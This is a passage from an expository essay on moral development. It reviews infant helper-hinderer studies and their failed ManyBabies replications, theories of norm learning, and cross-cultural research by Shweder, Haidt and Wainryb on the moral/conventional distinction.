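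Both versions draw on the infant studies, whose findings are now in doubt. Cecilia Heyes (2019), in *Is Morality a Gadget?*, recounts that a flaw in the original display went unnoticed for five years. The climber bounced at the top of the hill when it was helped, and was in a collision when it was hindered. In 2012, Damian Scarf and his colleagues pointed out that babies might like the bouncing, and found that they favoured whichever shape came with the bounce, even when it was the hinderer. Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom replied that the eyes on Scarf's climber did not stay pointing up the hill, so babies may not have understood that it was trying to reach the top. By 2018, according to a review that Heyes cites, researchers in other laboratories had found a preference for the helper in only 37% of their experiments. One of the failures was especially telling because Hamlin had given the researchers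 detailed advice on procedure. In that study, *A replication of Hamlin et al. (2007)*, 16 of 32 children aged 14 to 16 months reached for the helper, exactly the number expected by chance.

Infant laboratories then repeated the hill experiment together in a project called ManyBabies, described in *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (Lucca and colleagues, 2025). Thirty-seven laboratories on five continents tested 1,018 babies with the same video version of the experiment, and the analysis included 567 of them, aged five and a half to ten and a half months. About 49% chose the helper. In a version with an inanimate object in place of the climber, about 56% chose the shape that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from an even split, and babies showed no preference at any age. Lucca and colleagues conclude that the effect is weaker than earlier studies suggested,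 develops later, or does not exist.

Hamlin was one of the project's organisers. Babies Learning Language's *Some thoughts on ManyBabies 4* (2024), a blog post by another participant, praises her for seeing it through although it called some of her own work into question. The post offers two readings of the result. The 2007 finding may have been a false positive or the product of some confound. Or the preference may be real and this particular video may have failed to bring it out, perhaps because it moved too fast. The sample of a thousand babies was large, but they all saw the same shapes on the same hill. The post leaves both readings open, but concedes that even the second is discouraging, because a group of experts tried to design a display that would produce the effect and failed.

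Hamlin has continued to look for the core in younger infants. With Alessandra Geraci, Luca Surian and another colleague, she reported in *Nature Communications* in 2025 that five-day-old newborns prefer to look at helping events over hindering ones. In *Moral kombat (with Kiley Hamlin)* (2026), an episode of the podcast It's Innate, she discusses how to reconcile this result with the failed replication, and her recent trouble repeating classic findings in the laboratory, though not online. *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds* (McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026), which she co-wrote, concludes from a decade of ManyBabies projects that some infant findings replicate and others don't, and that larger samples alone can't fix the methods' weaknesses.

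So the hill experiment no longer supports nativism as strongly as nativists claimed. The more charitable reading preserves their hypothesis but makes the experiment a poor test of it. The newborn result would matter more if it held up. Heyes objects that moral psychologists take early appearance as proof of innateness, although babies learn very quickly. By six months, a baby has had thousands of chances to learn that the people who pick things up for her are good to have around, far more than a five-day-old has had. But the newborns in this study only looked, and a baby may look longer at something without approving of it.

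Even the positive results leave doubt about what the core contains. In the first experiment of *Infants use helping to infer the existence and strength of caring relationships*, a yellow ball struggles to push a boulder up a hill. One character helps, and another pushes the ball and boulder back down. The researchers then tested whether babies expected the earlier helper to help the same ball past a wall. A baby might expect this because she thinks the helper is nice, or because she thinks the helper cares about the yellow ball. As the title indicates, babies do make the inference about caring. Knowing who looks after whom is useful to a baby, but it is not yet a judgment that helping is good. In the study of eleven-month-olds, babies who looked more at helpers did not reliably evaluate a character who sometimes helped and sometimes hindered.

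### Rules from other people, and the feelings that go with them

Children in different societies grow up with different rules about food, sex, dress, burial and whom one may hit, and a child adopted into another society learns the rules of the people who raise her. These facts are easy to explain if children get their norms from the people around them. The philosophers Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich proposed such a theory in 2006. Kelly and Stich (2008) compare it with Turiel's theory in *Two Theories About the Cognitive Architecture Underlying Morality*.

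Sripada and Stich propose two innate mechanisms, one for acquiring norms and one for putting them to use. Suppose a girl sees her grandmother scold a cousin for wearing shoes in the house. The acquisition mechanism responds to signs that people punish some kind of behaviour, infers the rule they are enforcing and adds it to a store of rules. This happens automatically, whether or not she wants to learn the rule. The other mechanism then motivates her to take off her own shoes, even when nobody is at home, and to punish people who keep theirs on.

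The last point separates a norm from a rule she follows out of prudence. According to Kelly and Stich, someone who has internalized a norm doesn't need to believe that keeping it will do any good. If Sripada and Stich are right, the girl's commitment doesn't rest on a belief about consequences, so she should keep it even after learning that shoes bring in no dirt. The motives to comply and to punish last throughout a person's life and are found in every society, but the rules themselves vary from place to place. Children know some of their society's rules by age 3 to 5, and by 9 they already differ from children elsewhere in many of the ways that adults do.

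People may judge whipping, incest or disrespect for the dead in ways that fit neither the moral nor the conventional pattern, a problem that concerns Turiel's critics. Sripada and Stich's theory can easily accommodate such judgments because in their model all norms are stored together, and each can have its own details about who must follow it and how serious a violation is.

The model is weaker at explaining the facts that Turiel began with. In a 1985 experiment by Smetana, which Rottman and Young describe, preschoolers heard about unfamiliar acts. When an act made someone cry, and they saw a picture of the crying victim, they judged it immoral. When the act was forbidden but nobody was upset, they tended not to. If children learned norms mainly by noticing what people punish, the ban should have influenced their judgments at least as much as the crying. Nucci and Turiel's preschool teachers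 had also been about equally forceful with both kinds of offence. A defender could say that one story in an interview is not enough to teach a norm, and that the children were applying a rule about hurting that they had already learned. That is possible, but the defender would still have to explain why children readily extend that rule to new acts but not the rule about obeying teachers.

Heyes doubts that even the machinery behind moral concepts is innate. She distinguishes three sources of what a person knows: genes, direct experience of the world, and learning from other people. West African children, for example, learn from adults how to scrape, grate, wash and boil bitter manioc until it is safe to eat. A child who tried to work this out alone would probably be poisoned before succeeding. Heyes calls skills built from what others pass on "cognitive gadgets", and she asks whether morality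 is one.

To find out where moral concepts come from, a researcher must distinguish learning *about* other people from learning *from* them. Turiel's girl at the swing learns about other people, because she reaches her conclusion without relying on anyone else's opinion. If a teacher beside her gasps, she may also learn from the teacher, who has revealed her moral view without meaning to teach anything. Children spend their days among adults who wince, frown and say "poor thing", so the two kinds of learning usually happen together, and the observations in preschools could not separate them. Agreement between societies can't settle the matter either. People everywhere might pass on a rule against hitting because groups without one fall apart. Heyes writes that she spent a year reading moral psychology to find out whether morality is a gadget and failed, partly because the field rarely observes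 children in their ordinary lives.

In *Norms with Feeling* (2002), the philosopher Shaun Nichols tries to explain why some learned rules feel different from others. He argues that a moral judgment needs both a body of rules about what people may not do and an emotional response to the kind of act the rules forbid. We are upset when an earthquake kills someone, but we don't think the earthquake has done wrong. Breaking a school dress code violates a rule but upsets nobody. Hitting breaks a rule and upsets us, so it seems wrong even if a teacher allows it. This account fills the gap in Turiel's story of the swing. We feel sympathy for a boy who cries because he lost a race, but we don't condemn the winner because we have no rule against winning.

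If Nichols is right, people should answer questions about a rule much as they do about moral rules whenever a strong emotion backs it, even if the emotion has nothing to do with anyone's suffering. He tested this with disgust, using stories about people who broke rules of etiquette. In one story, a man at a dinner party snorts loudly, spits into his glass of water and then drinks it. Other offences were bad manners but not disgusting, such as drinking soup straight from the bowl. Participants thought the spitting was more serious, and they were less willing to say that it would be fine if the host allowed it. Their answers about spitting were closer to the usual answers about hitting than to those about pajamas. In a second experiment, people who don't disgust easily were more willing than people who do to let the host's permission settle the question.

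Edward Royzman, Robert Leeman and Jonathan Baron replied in 2009 with *Unsentimental Ethics*. They suspected that participants had not seen the spitting as harmless, since watching a man drink his own spit might upset the other guests even if the host allowed it. They asked participants whether they saw harm in the act, and argued that beliefs about harm to others explained the answers better than disgust did. If so, the dinner party fits Turiel's account. Participants were applying the familiar concern about hurting people, along with an informational assumption that Nichols had not expected.

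This is a serious objection, because Nichols chose disgust in order to study an emotion without a victim. It is not quite decisive, though, since people who already think something is wrong tend to find harm in it. Rottman and Young cite a study by Liu and Ditto in which people persuaded that capital punishment was wrong became less likely to believe that it deters crime. Nichols's participants might likewise have felt disgust, judged the act wrong, and then named the other guests as victims when asked about harm. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would have to change participants' beliefs about harm and see whether their judgments change too, rather than ask about harm afterwards. Still, Royzman and colleagues do shift the burden of proof, since harm was in the story all along.

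Nichols also makes a claim about which rules last that does not depend on the dinner party. He compared the rules in a handbook of manners for boys that Erasmus published in 1530 with present-day etiquette. Rules against disgusting acts, such as those involving spit and snot, had survived more often than others. He argues that a rule backed by an emotion is easier to remember and harder to give up. This comparison follows particular rules over centuries, so it cannot show how any one child thinks. It also covers manners rather than morals.

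Nichols's view would be stronger if emotions were fixed and culture varied the rules around them. Heyes also gives reasons to doubt that they are. Newborns cry when they hear crying, which could be inborn sympathy or a learned connection between the sound and their own distress. The learned connection seems to fit a 1971 study better, because newborns in it cried more at a recording of their own cries than at another newborn's, and less at the cries of a six-month-old. Adults' responses can also change quickly. In a 1982 experiment, people played a game in which they saw someone smile while they themselves grimaced, or the reverse. After only 16 such trials, they were more likely than others to grimace at a smile. Still, ordinary life almost always pairs other people's tears with something unpleasant for the onlooker too, so a learned sympathy could be as stable as an inborn one.

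### What each view expects to last

The views make different predictions about a child who learns that a forbidden act does no harm. For example, a boy's family might teach him never to whistle after dark because it brings illness into the house, and he might later learn that it doesn't. A domain theorist expects him to stop condemning it, because his concern was, and still is, for his family's health. Sripada and Stich should expect him to keep feeling that it is wrong, provided he had absorbed the rule as a norm. For Nichols, the answer depends on whether whistling in the dark still makes him uneasy. For Kohlberg, it depends on whether he had been thinking about illness or about what his father would do to him. Those who believe in an innate core can agree with the domain theorist, but they add that the boy never had to learn his concern for his family.

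| View | Source of the concern | What should last | What should change | Hardest finding for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The concept is rebuilt (Piaget, Kohlberg, theory-theory) | Reasoning about one's dealings with others | The matters people care about, such as life and promises | What makes an act wrong, and so the reasons for condemning it | Most preschoolers say hitting is wrong even if the teacher allows it |
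| Innate core (Hamlin, Wynn, Bloom) | Evolution | A liking for those who help and a dislike of those who hurt | Whom the concern covers, and how culture tunes it | No preference for helpers among 567 babies in 37 laboratories |
| Learned norms with feeling (Sripada and Stich, Heyes, Nichols) | Other people's rules, with emotions behind some of them | For Sripada and Stich, the motives to comply and punish; for Nichols, rules with strong emotions behind them | The content of the rules, from one community to another | Preschoolers judge an unfamiliar act by the victim's tears more than by a ban |
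| Social domain theory (Turiel) | Reasoning about what acts do to people | Concern for welfare and fairness, whatever authorities say | Factual beliefs, and skill in coordination | Some students judge incest wrong everywhere without mentioning harm |

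## Does the moral/conventional distinction hold across cultures?

Elliot Turiel's group developed the moral/conventional interview with American children. In the 1980s the anthropologist Richard Shweder put similar questions to people in Bhubaneswar, a Hindu temple town in eastern India, to find out whether they also treat some rules as moral and others as custom. For *Culture and Moral Development* (1987), Shweder, Mahapatra and Miller interviewed children aged 5 to 13 and adults from Brahman and "Untouchable" families in Bhubaneswar, and from Christian and Jewish families in Hyde Park, the neighbourhood around the University of Chicago.

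Shweder and his colleagues described 39 cases, about food, dress, forms of address, funerals, wife beating and much else. In one, a man walks up to a dog asleep on the road and kicks it. Indians and Americans agreed that this was wrong, and both gave answers that Shweder counted as moral. They disagreed about an eldest son who has a haircut and eats chicken the day after his father dies, and about a widow who eats fish two or three times a week. The Americans saw nothing wrong in either, while the Indians thought both were serious moral offences. Shweder and his colleagues found hardly any Indian answers that looked conventional, and concluded that people in Bhubaneswar treat the whole social order as a moral order.

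These findings challenged Turiel's theory in two ways. To an American, the son and the widow hurt nobody and violate nobody's rights, so a theory that limits morality to welfare, justice and rights cannot account for the Indian judgments. And if a whole town has almost no conventions, then not all children work out the difference between morality and convention. Shweder preferred a "social communication" theory, which gives a larger role to what children learn from the people around them.

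### Would the widow harm anyone?

Turiel, Melanie Killen and Charles Helwig replied to Shweder's study in another chapter of the same book, Kagan and Lamb's *The Emergence of Morality in Young Children* (1987). They argued that the Indians and the Americans had not judged the same acts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people in Bhubaneswar believed that if a son ate chicken the day after his father's death, the father's soul would not receive salvation. They also believed that fish is a "hot" food that stimulates sexual appetite, so a widow who ate it might have sex, offend her husband's spirit and cause great suffering. Shweder had recorded the belief about the son in an earlier paper.

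In the toy model, an American and a Brahman may both score 10 for concern about harming one's father. The American puts the chance that eating chicken harms the father at 0, and the Brahman puts it near 1. They reach opposite verdicts because their informational assumptions differ, and neither has a value that the other lacks.

The reply works for these two cases, but if spirits can be victims, a researcher can probably find a harm behind almost any rule. People may also believe in the harm because they already think the act is wrong. A devout son may think that his father's soul suffers because he himself has failed in his duty, much as a girl who hears that lying makes God sad may already think that lying is bad. To find out which belief comes first, a researcher has to change the belief about harm and see whether the condemnation changes too, as Cecilia Wainryb did in the experiments described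 in the next section.

Turiel's side also objected to Shweder's Chicago results. Haidt, Koller and Dias (1993) explain in *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?* that Shweder found few conventional judgments even among the Americans, although Turiel's colleagues had repeatedly found many. His questions may have made everyone sound strict. He had also picked cases to show that rules about food and dress can carry moral force, so they were not a fair sample of Bhubaneswar's rules. The evidence therefore better supports the claim that people in Bhubaneswar moralize some things that Chicagoans don't than the claim that they have almost no conventions.

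Domain theorists have since objected to claims about what "the Indians" think. Wainryb and Recchia argue in *Moral Lives Across Cultures* that such claims tacitly treat each culture as if its members all agreed, although people within a culture disagree and some resent its rules. They cite research in which 4- and 6-year-olds in Hong Kong distinguished matters that parents should control from matters that were a child's own business. Researchers have reported similar findings from India, Japan and Chile. Most people in a town could condemn a widow who eats fish while some widows thought the rule against it unjust, and a comparison of group averages would hide those widows' views. But the objection doesn't explain why the averages in Chicago and Bhubaneswar were so far apart.

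### Eating the dog

Jonathan Haidt, Silvia Koller and Maria Dias tried to answer Turiel's objections by using stories about offensive acts that hurt nobody and asking every participant whether anyone had been hurt. They interviewed 360 people in Recife, in the poor north-east of Brazil, in Porto Alegre, in its richer south, and in Philadelphia. In each city they interviewed 60 children aged 10 to 12 and 60 adults aged 19 to 26. Half of each group were better off and half were poorer, and the better-off adults were university students.

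In one story, a car kills a family's dog outside their house, and the family cook and eat it because they have heard that dog meat tastes good. In another, a woman cuts up her old national flag and cleans her bathroom with the pieces. A son promises his dying mother that he will visit her grave every week, and then is too busy to go. A brother and sister kiss passionately in a hiding place. Philadelphia's Board of Education would not allow this story in its schools, so the poorer children there heard instead about a boy who makes himself vomit so he can eat more candy. Adults also heard about a man who has sex with a dead chicken before cooking and eating it. For comparison, everyone heard about a girl who pushes a boy off a swing and hurts him, and about a boy who doesn't wear his school's uniform.

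After each story, the interviewers asked whether the act was wrong and why, whether anyone was hurt, whether it would bother the participant to see it, and whether someone should stop or punish the person. The last question was about generalizability. The interviewers described one foreign country where people do this very often and another where they never do, and asked whether both customs are all right or one of them is bad.

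The table gives the percentage of each group who said that one of the countries had a bad custom. The figures for the offensive acts are averages over five stories for adults and four for children.

| Group | Adults: offensive acts | Children: offensive acts | Children: no uniform | Children: pushing off the swing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recife, poorer | 70 | 93 | 87 | 100 |
| Recife, better off | 26 | 82 | 80 | 93 |
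| Porto Alegre, poorer | 64 | 86 | 37 | 97 |
| Porto Alegre, better off | 29 | 58 | 17 | 90 |
| Philadelphia, poorer | 63 | 72 | 17 | 93 |
| Philadelphia, better off | 14 | 25 | 3 | 63 |

Social class made a large difference among adults in all three cities. Poorer adults in Philadelphia answered much more like poorer adults in Recife than like the students who lived near them. Haidt has since said that the study found much greater variation between classes than between Brazil and the United States. That is true of the adults, but the children's answers depended at least as much on city as on class. Better-off children in Recife condemned the offensive acts more than three times as often as better-off children in Philadelphia.

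Differences in perceived harm did not explain this pattern. Adults named a victim other than the person acting in only 13% of cases, and how often they saw harm of any kind did not differ reliably by class or city. The researchers then looked only at answers from people who said that nobody was hurt but that the act would bother them. Among these, poorer adults still called the custom bad in 60% to 79% of cases, depending on the city, and students did so in 10% to 33%. In the groups that mostly condemned the acts, whether an act bothered people predicted their judgment better than whether they saw harm in it. In the more permissive groups, perceived harm was the better predictor.

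People's reasons differed too. Haidt and colleagues sorted them by three "codes" that Shweder had proposed after his work in India. The ethics of autonomy covers harm, rights and freedom of choice, the ethics of community covers duty, respect and one's place in a group, and the ethics of divinity covers purity and sin. The students in Philadelphia gave autonomy reasons 59% of the time, and poorer adults in Recife did so 15% of the time. Many of the poorer participants just restated the rule, as in "Because it's wrong to eat your dog." That answer fits Sripada and Stich's view that someone who has absorbed a norm needs no further reason to follow it.

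### How far to trust these answers

Haidt and colleagues used two questions to decide whether someone was moralizing, one about foreign customs and one about whether the person should be stopped or punished. Domain theorists reject the second question because people punish breaches of convention too. Haidt's own data support this objection. Sixty per cent of the adults thought the boy without a uniform should be stopped or punished, but only 17% thought his conduct would be bad in every country. The table above leaves out the punishment question for that reason.

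The question about foreign customs also has a weakness. Only half of the students in Recife condemned a country where girls often push boys off swings, though 80% thought that someone should stop or punish the girl in the story. The students were probably reluctant to criticize other countries, an attitude that universities encourage, since they could hardly have thought that pushing is harmless abroad. This reluctance may explain part of the gap between students and poorer adults. Haidt and colleagues answer that the students in Philadelphia also distinguished the pushing from the offensive acts more sharply than their poorer neighbours did, which general tolerance would not produce. In Recife, however, the two classes differed much less on this measure.

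Participants weren't asked whether the acts would be all right if someone in authority allowed them, so we can't say whether their judgments were independent of authority, the other half of the moral pattern. The story about a son who breaks a promise to his mother is also a problem. It is meant to be harmless, but Nucci and Turiel had counted broken promises as moral offences in their preschool study, and children condemned this act more often than the other three offensive acts they heard about. A domain theorist could drop the story from the averages, but would still have to explain why 80% of the poorer children in Philadelphia thought that eating one's dead dog is bad everywhere.

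A smaller worry is how the researchers found their participants. They stopped students on a walkway at the University of Pennsylvania and poorer adults outside a McDonald's in West Philadelphia. In Porto Alegre, the poorer adults were maids, gardeners and other manual workers in the homes of the students who took part. A maid whose employer's son took part may want to sound respectable. This can't explain the children's answers, because the researchers recruited them through their schools in all three cities.

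When children and adults heard the same stories, the children called the custom bad in 69% of cases and the adults in 39%, although the children were no more likely to see victims. In Recife, better-off children condemned the offensive acts nearly as often as poorer children (82% and 93%), while better-off university students did so only 26% of the time. If the students were much like those children when they were 11, their moral domain shrank as they grew up. We can't be sure, because these were different people and only some children go on to university. But the standard account, in which children extend their concern to more people, does not predict such a change. It looks more like people learning that some rules they thought applied to everyone are only their own.

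### Imagining a world without the rule

Royzman, Landy and Goodwin (2014), in *Are good reasoners more incest-friendly?*, offer another explanation for differences such as those between social classes. The interviewer asks people to suppose that the rules were different, and some people find this harder than others. Wearing pajamas to work, for example, distracts colleagues and embarrasses the firm, but only because people expect other clothes. Royzman and colleagues call this contingent harm, because it would vanish in a place where everyone wore pajamas to work. Selling someone a fake concert ticket does intrinsic harm, because the buyer will be turned away at the door whatever the local customs.

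A person has to set aside her reactions in this place to see that pajamas would be harmless in the other one. Royzman and colleagues suspected that people who are good at overriding a first impression would do this more readily. In two studies, they gave the Cognitive Reflection Test, three arithmetic puzzles that each invite a quick wrong answer, to about 700 American adults recruited online for a dollar each. They predicted that people with high scores would be less likely to call pajamas, or a kiss between a brother and sister, wrong everywhere, and that scores would make no difference to judgments of fraud and theft. They report that reflective people were more selective in what they moralized, and they suggest that reflection helps set the boundaries of the moral domain.

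On this account, a poorer adult with less schooling who says that eating the dog is wrong everywhere may have the same moral concerns as a student, rather than a wider morality, but less practice at answering hypothetical questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this explanation more disquieting than the cultural one.

Haidt's data suggest that difficulty with hypothetical questions only partly explains why people condemn other countries' customs. Among the poorer adults in Philadelphia, 10% said that going without a school uniform would be bad everywhere, so most could imagine a country with different rules about uniforms. Yet 57% condemned the country where people eat dogs, and 87% the one where men have sex with chickens. Difficulty with hypothetical questions can't explain this difference, unless disgust makes them harder. It could better explain the answers of the poorer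 children in Recife, 87% of whom said that a country without school uniforms has a bad custom. These children may not have understood the question, or they may have had no clear idea of a convention, as Shweder claimed about Bhubaneswar.

In pilot interviews, many children told Haidt and colleagues that eating with one's hands was wrong everywhere. The researchers feared that the children were trying to show how good they were, so before the real interview they explained to each child what a custom is, got her to agree that foreign food habits are fine, and contrasted these habits with slavery. If anything, this should have made the children more tolerant. Poorer children in Recife still hardly distinguished between the swing and the uniform, and the researchers could not show that they made any distinction. This result is the study's strongest evidence against the claim that every child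 separates morality from convention early.

Royzman and colleagues also correct a common impression about incest, which critics often cite as proof that morality extends beyond harm. In a 1991 study by Turiel, Hildebrandt and Wainryb, participants as a group treated incest more like a convention than like theft or murder. Some students gave the full moral pattern of answers, but 53% of participants thought incest should be legal in the United States, and 68% thought it should be legal in another country.

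### Children in other countries and other faiths

Most research with children outside the United States fits Turiel's view better. In 1986, Marida Hollos, Philip Leis and Turiel reported that Ijo children and adolescents in Nigeria distinguished moral from conventional offences much as American children do. Haidt and colleagues list several studies with the same result, including this one and one of an Amish-Mennonite community in the United States. They add, however, that researchers in Turiel's tradition had not yet compared American children with children elsewhere in a single study.

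The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds the same weakness in nearly all of this work. Researchers chose acts that look clearly harmful to a Westerner, such as hitting, or clearly harmless, such as using a teacher's first name. They did not ask the children whether anyone was harmed, and they included no cases like the dog or the flag. Children from different cultures who agree on the clear cases might disagree sharply on the others. For the same reason, the Nigerian study doesn't conflict with Haidt's results from Brazil, except over the uniforms in Recife.

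Religious rules are a harder test because believers don't think a teacher or a town vote could change them. Orthodox Jewish children gave mixed answers about such rules in Nucci and Turiel's 1993 study. A boy might think, for example, that he may not eat pork even if his teacher tells him to, and also that his Catholic neighbour does nothing wrong by eating it. His judgment fits only part of the moral pattern, since it is independent of authority but not generalizable.

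A closer parallel to Shweder's study comes from India, where Mahesh Srinivasan, Elizabeth Kaplan and Audun Dahl (2019) asked Hindu and Muslim children about Hindu rules, Muslim rules and acts that hurt people. Children of both religions tended to say that Hindus should follow Hindu rules and Muslims should follow Muslim ones, but that it would be wrong for members of either group to hurt others. So children can take a rule of their faith very seriously and still see that it binds only some people. Similarly, a Brahman in Shweder's study who says that a widow must never eat fish may be thinking only of Hindu widows, and may have no opinion about widows in Chicago. Asking whether the rule holds in "other countries" would not show whether the person thinks it binds everyone or only Hindus, unless the question said who lives there.

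Haleh Yazdi argues in *The Role of Culture in the Development of Prejudice and Moral Reasoning* (2022) that comparisons go wrong when researchers use the same measures, developed mainly for Western groups, all over the world. Wearing pajamas to school may be mildly funny in one country and unthinkable in another. Her two-stage model combines a standard set of items with others tailored to the culture. She and colleagues including Srinivasan asked children to rate how acceptable acts were, and then how that would change in a faraway country or if there were no rule against them. A second study gave Iranian children additional items and asked for their reasons. Yazdi concludes that the two-stage model captures the moral/conventional distinction in children from Canada, India, Iran and Korea.

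This result makes it unlikely that whole societies lack the idea of a convention. A researcher who looks for rules that local people treat as mere habits will probably find some, even in a place like Bhubaneswar, where Shweder did not set out to look for them. But a method that tailors the items to each culture cannot also show that cultures agree on which rules are moral. An Iranian and a Canadian child may both distinguish moral rules from conventional ones but sort particular rules differently, and Shweder and Turiel disagreed about which rules belong in each category.

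### Graver and stranger acts

The children in these studies mostly judged the conduct of other children. Two groups of researchers asked adults about worse conduct, to see whether harm always produces the moral pattern.

Daniel Kelly, Stephen Stich and colleagues (2007) gave adults an online questionnaire that included a story about an officer who whips a drunken sailor. Participants judged the whipping on a modern ship and on a ship 300 years ago, when whipping was a common punishment. Many more people accepted it on the ship of 300 years ago, although the date should not matter if harm makes an act wrong at all times and places. Daniel Fessler, Clark Barrett and colleagues (2015) then asked adults in seven societies, most of them small communities far from any university, about offences such as theft, wife beating and rape. People tended to judge the acts less severely if they had happened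 long ago or far away, or if an important person had said that they were acceptable.

Both studies seem to show that people's views about serious harm depend on authority and custom much more than the schoolyard research suggests. Stich sees the studies as a major challenge to the idea that authority independence and generalizability reliably go together in moral judgment.

The main trouble with the first study is that "OK" has more than one meaning. Someone who says that it was OK for an officer to whip a sailor in 1700 may mean only that the officer isn't to blame, since everyone he knew thought it proper, not that whipping was good. Participants may also have assumed that a drunken sailor was a greater danger to everyone on an old sailing ship. In that case, the date changed their factual beliefs as well as the customs in the scenario, and Turiel could explain their answers as he explained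 the answers about fish.

Jared Piazza and Paulo Sousa argued against Fessler and colleagues in 2016 that a milder rating is not the same as approval. Turiel's question was whether an act would still be wrong, and a participant who moves from "extremely bad" to "bad" still judges it wrong. The ratings do show that condemnation weakens with distance and permission, which the interviews with preschoolers did not suggest, but a person can be less angry about a man beating his wife in another century and still think it is wrong everywhere.

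In studies published in 2016 and 2020, Renatas Berniūnas and his colleagues asked participants in Mongolia and China about acts that offend without obvious harm, including eating a pet dog that a car has run over, cleaning a toilet with the national flag and defecating in a Buddhist temple. They asked whether anyone was harmed, as Haidt had, but they also asked Turiel's questions about whether an act would still be wrong if an authority allowed it or if it happened somewhere else. Participants still gave the moral pattern of answers for many of the acts they called harmless.

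Berniūnas's study is the best evidence that morality extends beyond harm for some people, because it corrected the faults that domain theorists had found in earlier studies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy still considers the question unsettled and in need of more careful research. The weak point may be how participants understood the question about harm. Someone who says that the mess in the temple harmed nobody may be thinking of injuries and not of the monks who have to find it and clean it up. Royzman, Leeman and Baron had asked whether anyone was "negatively affected" by the man who spat in his glass, and 71% of their participants said that the other guests were. A stricter wording would probably have given a lower figure. Until researchers vary the wording, we can't be sure how many of the acts that Berniūnas's participants judged harmless would still be judged that way.

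### The shared core and the disputed edge

Every group in these studies condemned unprovoked harm. People in Bhubaneswar and Chicago thought it wrong to kick a sleeping dog. In all twelve of Haidt's groups, between 77% and 100% thought that someone should stop or punish a girl who pushed a boy off a swing. The Hindu and Muslim children in India thought that nobody of either religion should hurt other people. People's beliefs about an act can change their judgment of it, and distance or permission can soften that judgment. But no one has found a community in which people see nothing wrong with hurting someone for no reason. This supports the claim that concern about harm is common to all cultures, though it does not show whether people are born with it or learn it.

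The number of acts besides harmful ones that people think are wrong everywhere varies by place and social class. Harmful acts make up most of what students in Philadelphia think is wrong everywhere, but much less of what poorer adults in Recife do. Some of the difference comes from beliefs about souls, spirits or illness, and some from how people answer hypothetical questions. Haidt's filtered results and Berniūnas's work suggest that neither explains all of it.

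Whether the remaining judgments are moral depends partly on what "moral" means. Haidt has accused his colleagues of being political liberals who narrowed morality to harm and fairness, and he points to the many cultures with rules about food, clothes and sex that people care about deeply. Stich (2019), in *The Quest for the Boundaries of Morality*, replies that everyone already knew such rules exist and matter to people. The dispute is about whether they are *moral* rules, and more examples won't settle it. Sackris, in *Dissolving the Moral-Conventional Distinction*, would give up the question. He thinks there are only norms that people take more or less seriously, depending mostly on the situation in which they consider the norm, and that Turiel found the features he did because Western philosophers had told him what to look for.

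Sackris is right that the features don't come as a fixed set. The Orthodox Jewish children gave one part of the moral pattern without the other. But authority independence and generalizability are separate facts about a person's judgment, and each can be worth knowing. A boy who thinks his own people must never eat pork, whatever anyone says, has a standing commitment, even though it doesn't extend to his neighbours. To learn whether this commitment would survive a change in his beliefs, a researcher would have to tell him something new about pork.

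## When judgments differ, do the facts differ or the values?

Two boys refuse to eat pork, one because he believes God forbids it and the other because he believes it makes people ill. Someone watching them at lunch couldn't tell that their reasons differ. But if a doctor convinces both that pork is as safe as chicken, the second boy has no reason left to refuse, while the first can agree with the doctor and still refuse.

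Turiel's and Shweder's sides disagreed about whether people in Bhubaneswar condemned a widow for eating fish because their values were different or because their beliefs about the facts were. The same question arises when a four-year-old and a ten-year-old disagree. If only their beliefs about the facts differ, they should agree once both know the same facts.

### Why a verdict does not reveal a value

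Suppose, again with invented numbers, that Ana, Ben and Cal all score the same act at 6 in the toy model, which multiplies concern about harm by the believed chance of harm. Ana cares a great deal about harm (10) but thinks it only fairly likely (0.6). Ben cares less (6) but is certain of it (1). Cal cares a little less than Ben (5) and thinks harm unlikely (0.4), which gives 2 points, and he adds another 4 because he objects to the act for a reason unrelated to harm.

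| | Verdict now | Verdict if harm is certain | Verdict if harm is impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| Ben | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Cal | 6 | 9 | 4 |

The first column can't distinguish Ana, Ben and Cal, however carefully a researcher collects the data. The second distinguishes Ana from Ben, and the third shows that Cal has a concern the others lack. So the researcher has to ask people to suppose the facts are different and judge again.

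Comparing Ana's 10 with Ben's 6 is still risky, because one child's "very bad" may be another's "quite bad". Comparing answers from the same child is safer. Ana's present verdict divided by her verdict when harm is certain is 0.6, and Ben's is 1. These ratios are the chances of harm the children had in mind, and they don't depend on whether a child tends to give high or low scores. The method is therefore better at finding a difference in beliefs than at measuring how much more one child cares than another.

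People can reach the same verdict on different grounds, as they did among the Druze of northern Israel, a traditional community in which husbands and fathers hold authority over the family. In *Moral Development in Culture*, Wainryb (2005) describes interviews that she and Turiel conducted there. When a husband objected to something his wife did, both men and women said that the wife should give in, and they spoke of duty and family roles. But women and girls also said that a husband might divorce, throw out or beat a wife who refused, and most of them thought that such demands were unfair and violated the wife's rights. A survey that recorded only whether the wife should give in would have suggested that the community agreed about male authority.

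### Changing the facts and asking again

In studies published in 1991 and 1993, Wainryb found that people's moral judgments depend on what they take the facts to be. For example, a girl who thinks spanking teaches children to behave may approve of a father who spanks his son. If she comes to think it teaches him nothing, she may condemn the same father, though she wanted what was best for the boy all along.

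Wainryb's interpretation draws on the psychologist Solomon Asch, who held that people judge the whole situation as they experience it. On this view, the girl judged two different acts, a painful lesson and a spanking that only caused pain, rather than simply responding to whatever detail the interviewer changed. Her change of mind is even evidence that she still cared about the boy, since learning that spanking doesn't work would not matter to someone indifferent to him.

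Young children already adjust their judgments in this way. In *Preschoolers Understand the Moral Dimension of Factual Claims*, Fedra and Schmidt (2018) had a puppet make false statements to preschoolers, such as "This water is clean!" Only some of these mistakes would lead to harm. The children judged a false statement more harshly when they expected harm from it. The statements were equally false in both cases, so the difference came from the harm the children expected.

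Children find it harder to judge a person who acts on a belief they think is false. In *Young Children's Evaluations of Acts Based on Beliefs Different From Their Own*, Wainryb and Ford (1998) interviewed 60 children, 20 each at ages 3, 5 and 7, about characters who did things that might be harmful or unfair. The characters acted on a factual belief the child shared, a factual belief the child did not share, or a moral belief the child did not share. For instance, a mother might refuse to give her sick son his medicine because she thinks medicine makes people worse (a factual belief) or because she thinks it is fine for boys to suffer (a moral belief).

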